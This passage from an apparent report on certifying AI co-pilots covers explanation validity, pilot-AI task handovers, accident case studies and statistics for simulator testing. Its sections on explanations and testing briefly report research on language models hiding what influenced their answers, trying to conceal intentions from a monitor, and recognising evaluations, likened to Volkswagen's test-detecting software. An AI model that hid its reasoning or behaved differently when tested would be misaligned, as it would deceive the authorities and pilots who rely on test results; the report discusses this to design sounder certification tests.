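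Without an explanation, the pilot has one less chance to notice bad advice. An authority should therefore require stronger evidence that a command is reliable if pilots have to follow it without being told the reasons. The system should also keep a record so that it can explain the command afterwards.

### Checking that an explanation is valid

EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA gives no means of compliance and does not define "valid". An explanation can be true without being the real reason for the system's advice. For example, a system might recommend the farther airport because crews in its training data usually went there, but tell the pilot, correctly, that the nearer runway is too short when wet. If the pilot then reported that the runway was dry, the system might keep its recommendation and give a different reason.

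Language models sometimes leave out of their written reasoning something that influenced their answer. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would not have learned from the reasoning why the answer changed.

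Written reasoning can be more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor when a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. This is less reassuring for simple recommendations, which a model may be able to reach before it writes any reasons. Like the sycophancy figures, these results come from older general-purpose models, but they show that an authority should not treat an explanation's plausibility as evidence that it is valid.

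A more direct test is to change the stated reason and see whether the advice changes. If the system gives a wet runway as its reason for rejecting the nearer airport, testers would rerun the case with a dry runway and everything else the same. They would also change things the explanation left out, such as the price of fuel, which should not affect the advice. The applicant could report how often, over thousands of cases, the advice responded as the explanation implied. Testers have to allow for decisions with more than one sufficient reason. For example, a runway that is closed as well as wet would still be unsuitable after it dried.

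Another approach builds the explanation from the same steps as the decision. The monitor by Luvini and colleagues does this by checking written rules against a timed list of observations. When it reports a violation, it identifies the rule and the observations that broke it. In a reconstruction of the Überlingen collision, it reported 31 seconds before impact that the Tupolev was descending against a TCAS command to climb. An inspector can repeat the calculation and confirm that the stated reason produced the reported violation.

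Even this kind of explanation depends on what the system heard. The researchers took the radio calls and aircraft data for Überlingen from the accident report, so the reconstruction did not test speech recognition. If a system recorded "descend two four zero zero" as an instruction to descend to 400 feet, it could correctly explain that it was following the clearance it had recorded. An explanation based on speech should include the recorded instruction, "cleared to 400 feet", so that the pilot has a chance to notice the 2,000-foot error.

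## Changing the division of tasks during operation

Objective HF-09 covers changes in who does what. It requires the AI system to modify the task allocation pattern, accept a modification, or both. Mishearing such a change can affect more than the single instruction affected by a misheard altitude. If "you have the radio" is misheard, nobody may answer air traffic control, or two team members may answer at once.

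EASA gives examples of micro and macro adjustments to the division of tasks. In the micro example, a pilot who is busy on the radio asks the system to perform one check. In the macro example, the pilot tells the system to handle communications for the rest of the flight. Two human pilots already divide their work this way, under airline policies that make one of them the pilot flying and the other the pilot monitoring. With an AI partner, the designers define the roles during development.

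The 2024 wording is loose in two places. "Modify and/or accept" would let an applicant comply with either a system that only follows the pilot's requests or one that reassigns tasks on its own. The means of compliance requires both parties to be able to react to a change in real time, but not to agree to it. EASA also wants operators to be able to customise the system. If "operators" means airlines, an airline could choose a combination of settings that the applicant never tested, so the applicant should offer only tested combinations.

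NPA 2025-07 seems to keep the basic idea, since 120magl lists dynamic task allocation among its human-centred design rules.

### Changing tasks is different from learning in service

A system can follow a fixed rule for changing its tasks, such as offering to take the radio whenever the pilot is overloaded. If its model learns in service, the rule itself can change as the model adjusts its parameters to data from the flights it is on. EASA told Halldale that under the current proposal "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers can still retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

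Barring models from learning in flight keeps the test evidence valid, because that evidence applies to the version the applicant tested. If models learned in flight, two aircraft delivered with identical software could divide tasks differently a month later.

Personal settings are harder to classify. Suppose a pilot declines ten offers of help, and the system responds by waiting for a higher workload before it offers again. Data from service have then changed the system's behaviour without anyone retraining a model, and the system now offers less help to a pilot who may be overconfident. It would be safer to measure each pilot's baseline before the flight, keep any adjustment within tested limits and delete the adjustment afterwards. An authority could check this by replaying the same recorded flight before and after a month of service, when the system should make the same offers both times.

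### A handover from start to finish

Suppose an airliner is flying around thunderstorms on a busy radio frequency. A complete handover of the radio could go like this:

1. **Trigger.** The controller has called four times in two minutes, and the pilot has missed one of the calls.
2. **Offer.** The system says, "I can take the radio until we are clear of the storms." This specifies both the task and when it ends.
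3. **Acceptance.** The pilot says, "Take the radio." If the pilot says nothing, the pilot keeps it.
4. **Transfer of information.** The system states what it knows: "Cleared to nine thousand feet, no open requests." The pilot adds that the controller still owes them an answer about a left turn.
5. **Confirmation.** The system says, "I have the radio," and the display shows it as the owner. Until then, the pilot answers any call.
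6. **Return.** Past the storms, the system offers the radio back and reports what it has agreed to. It stops transmitting once the pilot says, "I have the radio."

Pilots exchange the flight controls in a similar way. The pilot giving them up says "you have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "you have the flight controls". The current owner keeps the task until the new one confirms, even if the handover is interrupted. This rule fails if the current owner is unconscious, so an applicant needs a separate procedure for that case.

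A single check does not need six steps; a request such as "check the landing weight" and an answer are enough. Even handing over the radio has to save more effort than it takes. If the handover takes 15 seconds and each call would have taken the pilot five, it saves time from the fourth call onward.

### What should start the change

| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The pilot asks the system to take the radio | The pilot knows about the change | A pilot who most needs help may be too busy to ask |
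| An event | The cabin loses pressure | Predictable and easy to test | The same event may overload one crew and not another |
| Performance | The pilot misses two radio calls | Responds to a visible problem | Help comes after the work has already suffered |
| Body signals | Brain activity indicates high workload | Could act before the pilot makes a mistake | Signals are noisy and differ between people |

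Experiments have found benefits from using physiological signals to decide when automation should take over tasks. Wilson, Lambert and Russell (2000) used a simulated flight task in which a neural network estimated workload from physiological data, and automation took over some of the participants' tasks when workload was high. Tracking errors fell by 44% and resource-management errors by 33%, compared with no help. However, having fewer tasks would help at almost any time, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from good timing.

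In 2016, Aricò and colleagues tested the timing more directly with 12 student air traffic controllers in a realistic simulator. Their system used the students' brain activity to decide when to switch automation on. It did this mostly in demanding periods, and the students' mental workload fell. The next step would be to repeat the trial with working controllers and compare the brain signal with a much simpler trigger, such as the number of aircraft in the sector.

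In a 2005 air traffic control experiment, Kaber and colleagues found that people adapted better when automation temporarily took over gathering information or carrying out actions than when it took over analysis or decisions. A first product could therefore hand checks and data entry to the automation and leave the choice of a diversion airport to the pilot.

Two projects under SESAR, the EU's air traffic management research programme, are developing digital assistants that are closer to real products. Collins presented JARVIS and Honeywell presented DARWIN at EASA's AI Days in August 2025, but EASA's account contains no results for either. In November 2025, researchers were still analysing simulator results for AIR-DA, the JARVIS flight-deck assistant. So neither project yet gives authorities any data on how well pilots and assistants exchange tasks. The most useful data would be how long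 each handover took, how many offers pilots refused, and how often a task went undone.

For now, the safest combination is probably to let the pilot request a change at any time, let events trigger changes that crews can rehearse, and have the system offer a change, rather than make it, in response to performance or body signals. A false reading would then briefly interrupt the pilot but not take away a task.

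### Why the system needs two thresholds

Suppose a system calculates a workload index from 0 to 1 every ten seconds and takes over the radio when the index reaches 0.7. Small fluctuations around 0.7 will pass the task back and forth if the system returns the radio whenever the index falls below that value, but not if it waits until the index has fallen to 0.5. The table uses invented readings and assumes at first that the handover does not affect them.

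| Time (seconds) | Index | Who has the radio, one threshold (0.7) | Who has the radio, on at 0.7 and off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | Pilot | Pilot |
| 10 | 0.72 | System | System |
| 20 | 0.68 | Pilot | System |
| 30 | 0.71 | System | System |
| 40 | 0.66 | Pilot | System |
| 50 | 0.73 | System | System |
| 60 | 0.58 | Pilot | System |
| 70 | 0.49 | Pilot | Pilot |

Using two thresholds instead of one reduces the number of times the radio task switches between the human and the AI from six to two in 50 seconds. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

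In practice, the handover lowers the index, because the pilot has less to do afterwards. If giving up the radio lowers the index by 0.15, a reading of 0.72 drops to 0.57. With a single threshold, the system would return the radio at once, the index would climb back to 0.72, and the cycle would repeat even if the flight had not changed. The lower threshold of 0.5 prevents this.

But if giving up the radio lowers the index by 0.25, the reading drops to 0.47, and the system returns the radio with either design. For a task that lowers the index by r, the condition for a stable return is:

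r < upper threshold − lower threshold

The gap here is 0.2, so these thresholds suit only tasks that account for less than 0.2 of the index, with some margin for noise. The applicant should measure r for each task the system is allowed to take. For larger tasks, a minimum holding time, such as two minutes, would slow the cycle but not end it.

A wide gap can also prevent a task from returning to the pilot. If the index settles at 0.6, the system keeps the radio indefinitely, even though the pilot could have handled it from the start. The system should therefore also offer the task back after a set time.

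### Asiana 214: a task changes hands unnoticed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco too high. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. To descend faster, he selected an autopilot mode called flight level change. The autopilot's target altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

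That movement put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled the speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that none of the three pilots on the flight deck noticed the change. The pilot flying expected the autothrottle to maintain the target speed of 137 knots, but the speed fell to about 103 knots. The crew tried to go around when the aircraft was below 100 feet, too late for it to climb away. It hit the seawall before the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

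Pilots call this mode confusion, when the crew acts as if the automation were in a different mode from the one it is in. In HF-09's terms, responsibility for speed passed from the machine to the pilot without an offer, an acceptance or a confirmation. The display showed HOLD, which described the autothrottle's state but not the pilot's new task. A message such as "Speed control off, you have speed" would have been harder to misunderstand.

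The 777 also had a protection that could activate the autothrottle if the speed became too low, but it did not work in HOLD. EASA had criticised the same exception in its 2011 review of the Boeing 787 because it looked inconsistent to a pilot. An AI partner could have many such exceptions, particularly if its rules for taking and returning tasks vary with the phase of flight. Applicants should treat each exception as a risk and remove those they cannot justify.

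A system's mode can also change what a command means. The Air Current, an aviation news service, cites the 1992 crash of Air Inter flight 148, which killed 87 people. The crew appears to have intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but a pilot probably failed to change the autopilot's mode before entering the command. The autopilot treated the entry as 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times the intended rate. A spoken instruction to an AI system could fail the same way, so the system should confirm the unit as well as the number.

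### Tasks that nobody owns

In December 1972, Eastern Air Lines flight 401 was near Miami when a landing gear light did not come on. The autopilot held the aircraft at 2,000 feet while everyone on the flight deck tried to find out why. Someone probably nudged the control column, which switched off the altitude hold. Nobody was watching the altitude, and the aircraft descended slowly into the Everglades, killing 101 people.

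An allocation pattern could have the same gap if it assigned only the visible tasks. For example, "the system has the radio" assigns the task of talking to the controller. But someone also has to remember that the controller promised a lower altitude in ten miles, and notice if the call never comes, which the pilot did before the handover without thinking of it as a task.

SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) gives developers without human factors expertise a method for finding such tasks. It uses hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a job into goals and smaller steps. The developers first describe how people do the work today, then divide it between the person and the machine, and assess the risks of that division. How useful the method is for HF-09 depends on whether the analysis includes mental work, such as remembering and waiting,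 which a recording of button presses would miss.

### Lost skill and slow takeovers

Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA feared that people would lose knowledge and skills if AI took over their tasks. Research on existing automation suggests that thinking skills may be more vulnerable than hand flying. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

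After a macro adjustment, such as giving up the radio for much of a long flight, a pilot can still speak to a controller but has missed hours of calls that show where other aircraft are and which altitudes are rough. To take the radio back, the pilot needs that information as well as the latest clearance.

Briefly returning an automated task to a person can keep them alert. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants flew a simulation for three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. Everyone was poor at noticing the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards they noticed significantly more of its failures than participants whose engine monitoring had stayed automated throughout. An AI partner could similarly offer the pilot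 a task during a quiet cruise, although the pilot may resent extra work meant only to keep them attentive.

The time a person needs to take over also varies widely. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car when there was no emergency. An AI system that gave every pilot five seconds' notice could leave the slower ones too little time. Pilots have more training than drivers, but they may also have more to understand before they can act, so applicants need to measure pilots' takeover times themselves, after hours of monitoring rather than at the start of a session.

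In its means of compliance for HF-09, EASA says that the user needs to "stay in the loop". Its 2026 conference paper acknowledges that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and that a workable human role includes recovery. For HF-09, an applicant should therefore demonstrate that pilots have a button for taking a task back and that they can take it back successfully.

### Garmin Autoland: taking over everything at once

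Garmin's Emergency Autoland is a certified system that takes over almost every task without negotiating. It is conventional, predictable automation for smaller aircraft, first approved in 2020. It is available on more than 15 models but has only one recorded activation in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

A pilot or passenger can start an emergency autoland system with a button. Franklin (2021) explains for EASA in *Emergency Autoland* that the system can also start by itself if the pilot is inactive, the aircraft is in an unsafe attitude or the cabin loses pressure. It picks an airport using factors such as runway length, fuel, terrain and weather, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It begins to inform the people on board within 15 seconds of activation, and it broadcasts its plans by radio. It cannot act on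 an air traffic controller's instructions. The pilot can switch it off at any time.

On 20 December 2025, a King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. The pilots were conscious but left Autoland on, and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver. Garmin called this the first use of Autoland "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency" in a statement reproduced in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

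The landing succeeded, but the division of tasks was poor. Autoland repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation" although the pilots were not incapacitated, and it could not let them handle the radio while it flew. One of them said on the emergency frequency that they could not use any other, and another voice pointed out that they would have to cancel Autoland to switch. The tower controller, on a different frequency, treated the aircraft as having no radio. The operator described the system as "binary (all-or-nothing)" and gave this as one reason the pilots left it on, along with icing, cloud, mountains and the unexplained pressure loss.

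The Air Current reports that Garmin's safety case for Autoland assumed an incapacitated crew, which allowed the company to certify it to a lower standard of reliability than an airliner's automatic landing system. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland failed to land safely once in 100 activations. It would still save 99 of 100 flights whose only pilot was unconscious. But if conscious pilots would have landed safely in 999 of 1,000 emergencies in which Autoland was activated, leaving the landing entirely to the system would make it ten times more dangerous. Pilots would reduce that risk by supervising Autoland closely, provided they know when to intervene.

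The King Air's pilots may not have had the information to do so. Autoland cannot abandon a landing and go around, and The Air Current found that the flight manual supplement does not mention this. The supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but King Air Magazine writes that Garmin designed it for other emergencies too. The crew relied on a pilot's legal authority to depart from the rules in an emergency.

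Certification should test each takeover by an AI partner for every state the user might be in. The system could ask, "Are you able to fly?" and take over every task only if nobody answered. A conscious crew could choose to keep control of the radio, and the broadcast would say "crew responding" instead of "pilot incapacitation".

### Which patterns and transitions to test

If a system could exchange six tasks independently, there would be 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide them and 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible changes from one division to another. No applicant could test them all with pilots. A better approach is to approve a few patterns and prohibit the rest, as in this example for a descent:

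| Pattern | Pilot's tasks | AI system's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Attitude, speed, radio | Monitoring |
| Radio relief | Attitude, speed | Radio, open requests, monitoring |
| Speed support | Attitude, radio | Speed, monitoring |
| System unavailable | Everything | None |

Four patterns allow 4 × 3 = 12 transitions. This falls to ten if the applicant requires the crew to go through the normal pattern when changing between radio relief and speed support. A system that also takes over from an unconscious pilot needs a fifth pattern, and probably stronger evidence for it.

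For each transition, the applicant should specify who can start it, what information has to pass, how long it takes, the latest safe moment to begin, and who has the task if nobody answers. The simulator tests should then include the cases most likely to break it:

- The pilot and the system both try to take the task, or both try to give it up.
- The system fails after the offer but before the confirmation.
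- The pilot grabs the controls without saying anything.
- A collision warning sounds halfway through the transfer.
- The workload index hovers around a threshold for ten minutes.
- The system has to return the task without warning after two hours.

A SAGAT freeze after each case would show whether the pilot's answers about who has each task, including remembering open requests, match the system's log. If the pilot thinks the system is controlling the speed but the log shows that task as the pilot's, the test has reproduced the confusion on Asiana 214, even if the aircraft is still flying at the right speed.

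## How an authority could test these capabilities

Under each of the nine objectives from HF-01 to HF-09, the applicant should design the AI system "with the ability to" do something. This wording doesn't distinguish a system that identifies the right fault in nine emergencies out of ten from one that does so in two out of ten. Before an authority can approve or refuse a system, somebody has to decide how often it must succeed, how quickly and in what conditions.

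### Turning an ability into a pass criterion

The table turns part of HF-06, the objective on diagnosis, into a pass/fail requirement. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

| Part of the requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Single-pilot approach in cloud, with normal radio traffic |
| Event | Two airspeed sensors disagree and the autopilot disconnects |
| Required result | The system names the sensors as the cause or reports the cause as unknown, and the pilot starts a safe procedure |
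| Time limit | 15 seconds for the diagnosis, 30 more for the pilot |
| Threshold | 95% of runs, shown with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | Scripted tests of the system, then simulator runs with pilots who do not know what will fail |
| Effect of failure | The pilot follows the wrong procedure close to the ground |

The required result covers the pilot's action as well as the diagnosis. "Cause unknown" is an acceptable diagnosis because the applicant would otherwise have a reason to build a system that guesses.

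Researchers have already written criteria like these for emergency procedures. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergency tasks in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft. The model read instruments and set switches while an imagined pilot flew. A run passed only if the model met every goal and broke no safety constraint, and a violation still counted if the model later put the switch back.

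The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, passed 72.6% of its runs. It did much better on more lenient measures, avoiding safety violations in 97.3% of runs and averaging 0.935 out of 1 for meeting goals. Across all the models, two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical results but left other required steps undone. An applicant allowed to choose the measure after the trial could therefore make the same system look nearly ready or clearly unready.

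The models had no handbook or checklist to consult, so their scores are weak evidence of how a product that could look up the procedure would perform. The method is more useful than the scores, partly because Yuan and colleagues also checked the tasks. A program that did nothing had to score zero, and a reference solution had to pass. In a teaming trial, the equivalent of the do-nothing program is a pilot with the AI system switched off. If pilots handle the event just as well without the system, the scenario cannot show that it works.

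The threshold should depend on what happens when the team fails. For large aeroplanes, EASA's guidance tolerates failures with major effects about once in 100,000 flight hours and failures with hazardous effects about once in 10 million. Suppose an autopilot disconnects on approach once in 10,000 flight hours, and mishandling it has major effects. The team may then mishandle this share of the disconnections:

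(1 / 100,000) / (1 / 10,000) = 10%

If the effects were hazardous, the share would be 0.1%. Different kinds of event must also share the allowance. If 20 equally common events could have major effects, each would get a twentieth of it, or 0.5%. The 95% threshold in the table would be strict enough for two such events but not for 20. Authorities do not normally assign failure rates to software or pilots, so this calculation cannot replace the assurance level. It does give the applicant and the authority a reason for choosing one threshold over another.

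### How EASA scales its objectives

In Chapter D of Issue 02, EASA adjusts its objectives to the AI level and the assurance level. Some objectives apply to every system from Level 1A upwards, while others apply only from Level 1B, 2A or 2B. The assurance level determines whether the applicant must satisfy an objective with independence, must satisfy it without independence, or may choose whether to satisfy it. Independence means that someone other than the developer checks the work.

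An application's AI level is largely separate from how critical it is to safety. EASA points out that even a Level 1A application could be safety-critical. A Level 2B system that only discussed smoother cruising altitudes with the pilot might need much less rigour.

This scaling determines which objectives apply and who checks them, but not how well the system must perform. HF-06 has the same wording at every assurance level, and EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 gives no thresholds for teaming either. The applicant and the authority therefore have to agree on thresholds for each project, preferably before the applicant has any results. EASA expects to handle the first applications through special conditions and Certification Review Items, which would be natural places to record those thresholds. It anticipated no change to the certification rules for Levels 1A to 2A, but new guidance and possibly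 new specifications for Level 2B.

### Layers of evidence

No single kind of test can cover both a machine's rare errors and a person's reactions. The case counts below are rough guesses at what is practical.

| Layer | What it can show | Cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Which tasks, faults and handovers need testing | All that the analysts can list | Misses what nobody thought of |
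| Component tests | Error rates of the speech recogniser, fault detector or route planner | Hundreds of thousands | No pilot |
| Scripted dialogues | Whether the system responds correctly to true, false and ambiguous replies | Tens of thousands | A script does not react as a person would |
| Simulator trials | What pilots do with the system | Tens to hundreds | Few runs, and pilots expect trouble |
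| Monitoring in service | How often problems occur on real flights | Millions of flight hours | Begins after approval |

An applicant can combine results from different layers of testing by splitting a claim into parts. Suppose scripted tests show that the system warns the pilot in time in 99% of cases, and simulator trials show that pilots respond correctly to 95% of timely warnings. The team then succeeds in 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%, of cases. This calculation is valid only if the simulator trials include the situations in which the system performs poorly. For example, its warnings may come late and garbled in heavy radio traffic, when the pilot is also least able to use them.

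The layers do not fully cover ordinary flights. A partner that gives one needless warning in 500 flights would probably give none in a simulator trial, but an airline with 1,000 flights a day would get two a day. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 allows for "shadow operations", in which a system gathers data from real operations before anyone relies on it. If the system recorded its advice without showing it to pilots, the applicant could count needless warnings over thousands of flights, but would still not know how pilots would have responded to them.

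### What existing guidance and research contribute

Under AMC 25.1302, the guidance that accompanies the rule on flight-deck equipment, an applicant can show compliance by comparing the design with an already approved one, describing it, analysing it, evaluating it with pilots, or testing it in its final form. Evaluations can start early with a mock-up or simulator. The guidance calls for more scrutiny of equipment that is novel, complex or closely integrated with other systems, and an AI partner would be all three.

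Comparison with an approved design is the weakest of these methods for AI, because a retrained model can have the same screens and menus as its predecessor and still give different advice. Pilot evaluations work better, but they often rely on a few crews and expert judgement. A few crews can reveal a confusing display, because it will trouble many pilots, but they would probably miss a system that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 50. If ten crews each had one conversation with it, there would be an 82% chance that none of them encountered the problem.

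EASA considers CS 25.1302 still valid for AI, as long as additional means of compliance fill the gaps. The guidance may also change for other reasons, because EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* proposes amendments on flight crew equipment.

EASA's research project on machine learning approval, MLEAP, contributes mainly to component tests. It covers generalisation (how well a model performs on new data), the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of algorithms and models. One test application was transcribing air traffic control speech. Such work supports objectives LM-04 and LM-14, under which the applicant gives a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data and then verifies that limit with test data. These limits normally assume that the new data resemble the old, an assumption that is most doubtful in an emergency. A good result for the speech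 recogniser also would not show whether a pilot notices its errors.

HAIKU's human factors requirements are much closer to teaming. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* sets out 165 of them in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. They go further than EASA's objectives by also covering staff competence, well-being and the practices of the organisation that uses the system. This is useful because an airline could undo the benefits of a good design by training its pilots badly. According to the paper, the arrival of screen-based "glass" cockpits led at first to a spate of accidents involving automation, and learning from experience will be too slow for AI.

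HAIKU's teams applied the requirements to three prototypes, two for the cockpit and one for a control tower, to see whether they gave designers new insights that the designers found convincing. Early results were positive, which makes the set a good checklist for finding omissions. The results do not show that systems meeting more of the requirements have fewer accidents, or even fewer errors in a simulator, so a certifier should not approve a system just because it meets all 165.

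The set also has a gap that matters for conversation. The AI Act contains no general ban on large language models in safety-critical systems, but the paper assumes that it does and concentrates on narrower machine learning. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 cautiously allows for off-the-shelf language models under strict limits on criticality. An applicant using one would need extra requirements for outputs that vary between runs.

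### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a team passes every run of a simulator trial. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the authority can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

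| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After ten runs without a failure, the shortcut 3/n puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 30%, which is too high, so small trials need the exact formula. Showing a failure rate of one per billion hours through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is why authorities regulate the development process as well as the results.

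One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. An applicant that fixes the fault and reruns the failed scenario should not report 300 successes, because the fix produces a new version and the 299 earlier successes belong to the old one. The US Department of Defense's (2025) guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems similarly lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons why results from particular tests are hard to generalise. Computers can repeat the scripted tests overnight after each change, but pilot trials are expensive to repeat, so the applicant should finish most of its changes before starting them.

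A strict test will also reject some good systems. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 74%. The applicant therefore needs either a system much better than the threshold or a longer trial that allows a few failures. The applicant has to choose the length in advance, because a trial that continues until the results look good is much weaker evidence.

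These bounds apply only to the situations in the trial. An authority can inject rare events into the trial so that they occur more often, but somebody has to think of them first. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose hazardous situations. The user chooses an outcome, such as damage to the aircraft, and the tool writes a combination of causes and a narrative. It links each situation to similar incidents in NASA's collection of voluntary safety reports.

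One version scores a combination by checking how many of its parts have occurred before with the same outcome, while requiring the whole to differ from past events. This could produce good test scripts, such as one that combines icing, a failed flight computer and a misunderstanding on the radio. But the score only records whether a combination has a precedent, so it does not measure how often the combination will happen. Mascia and colleagues intend experts to review every scenario. They also leave out the report fields about a second aircraft, so testers would need another source for conflicts between aircraft.

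### Runs that depend on one another

The 3/n rule exaggerates the evidence if the same pilots or situations appear repeatedly. Suppose 30 pilots fly ten runs each. A pilot who understands the system well will probably pass all ten, so the later runs add less information than ten new pilots would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

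Here m is the number of runs per pilot, and ρ measures how similar a pilot's results are from run to run, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 runs count as 300 / 2.8, or about 107 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 2.8%. If ρ is 1, they count as only 30, and the bound is about 10%. A trial with no failures provides no data for estimating ρ, so the cautious choice is to count pilots instead of runs.

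Language models' results also depend on the situation, even though their output can vary when the input does not. Yuan and colleagues ran each of their 73 tasks three times per model. GPT-5.6-sol passed 72.6% of its runs. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed all three runs on about 38% of tasks (0.726³), but it did so on 53%. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, so the 219 runs gave less information about how it would handle new emergencies than 219 different tasks would have.

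Repeated runs still matter, because the models sometimes omitted steps that they had performed in another run of the same task. Three runs can easily miss a problem. A system that fails a given scenario 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing it three times in a row, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An applicant could use many different scenarios to estimate the overall failure rate, then repeat the most dangerous ones dozens of times with small changes in wording, accent and timing. It should report the worst scenario as well as the average, because a system that is right 99% of the time overall could still be wrong every time there is smoke in the cockpit.

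Fixing the model's random settings would make a test repeatable but not necessarily representative. The system might give the same good answer to "Can we still land?" every time but a bad one to "Are we still OK to land?", so the tests also have to vary how questions are worded.

### Pilots who learn and systems that detect the test

A particular failure can surprise a pilot only once. After the first autopilot failure, the pilot will watch for another, so the second run will measure preparation instead of surprise. The critical event should therefore come first, or after several uneventful flights, and the authority should analyse each pilot's first encounter separately. If pilots fly both with and without the system, half should start with it and half without, so that practice does not favour one condition.

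Pilots may also check a reliable system less as they get used to it. To measure this, an applicant could bring some pilots back after weeks of routine use and only then make the system give wrong advice.

The system may behave differently in a test than in service. Even software without AI can do this. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, exposed in 2015, detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the full emission controls during them, but reduced those controls on the road. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could often tell transcripts of evaluations from those of real use, though less well than people. A model that can detect a test may still act the same in it, but an authority has less reason to assume so.

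Even a simple image classifier, which has no representation of being tested, may respond to features found only in the simulator, such as unnaturally sharp runway edges. Testers can make the simulator more like the aircraft by sending the system data in the same format, with real call signs, ordinary delays and sensor noise. They can also replay recorded flights and compare the system's behaviour with its behaviour in shadow operations. If it gives twice as many warnings in the simulator as in matching real situations, testers need to find out why before anyone relies on the simulator results.

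The authority should also keep some scenarios secret, because a developer can tune a system to known tests without intending to cheat. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. Running the secret scenarios would suit an independent laboratory.

### A test plan for Proxima

Suppose Proxima, EASA's imagined virtual co-pilot, is helping the only pilot of an airliner on an instrument approach to Frankfurt. The aircraft is ten nautical miles from the runway at about 3,500 feet when the autopilot fails. The reported visibility along the runway is 700 metres.

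European rules for today's single-pilot flights normally require at least 800 metres of visibility for this kind of approach. They allow as little as 550 metres if a suitable autopilot or approved head-up guidance takes the aircraft down to the height where the pilot decides whether to land. This aircraft has no head-up guidance, so the approach is no longer permitted if the autopilot is lost. The pilot may not continue below 1,000 feet above the airport unless the reported visibility improves. At 160 knots, the aircraft will reach that height in about two and a half minutes.

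The following tests cover the five capabilities. All thresholds are illustrative, and EASA has not proposed them.

| Capability | Injected event | Wrong system output | Wrong pilot proposal | Measure and illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing situation awareness | Visibility falls from 900 to 700 metres while the pilot is on the radio | Proxima still displays 900 metres | The pilot tells Proxima to use 900 metres | Both know the latest report within 20 seconds in 95% of runs |
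| Diagnosis | Two airspeed sensors disagree and the autopilot disconnects | "Autopilot failed, instruments normal" | Re-engage the autopilot | Right cause, or "cause unknown", within 15 seconds in 95% of runs |
| Judging the pilot's plan | The pilot has to fly by hand with 700 metres of visibility | Proxima applies the 550-metre limit and approves the landing | Continue the approach | Warning at least 30 seconds before the 1,000-foot limit in 99% of runs; objections to at most 5% of sound plans |
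| Negotiation | The pilot disputes the warning, citing a new report from the tower | Proxima recommends an airport that has closed | "Tower says 900", when the tower said 700 | Correct response to 95% of true reports and 95% of false ones |
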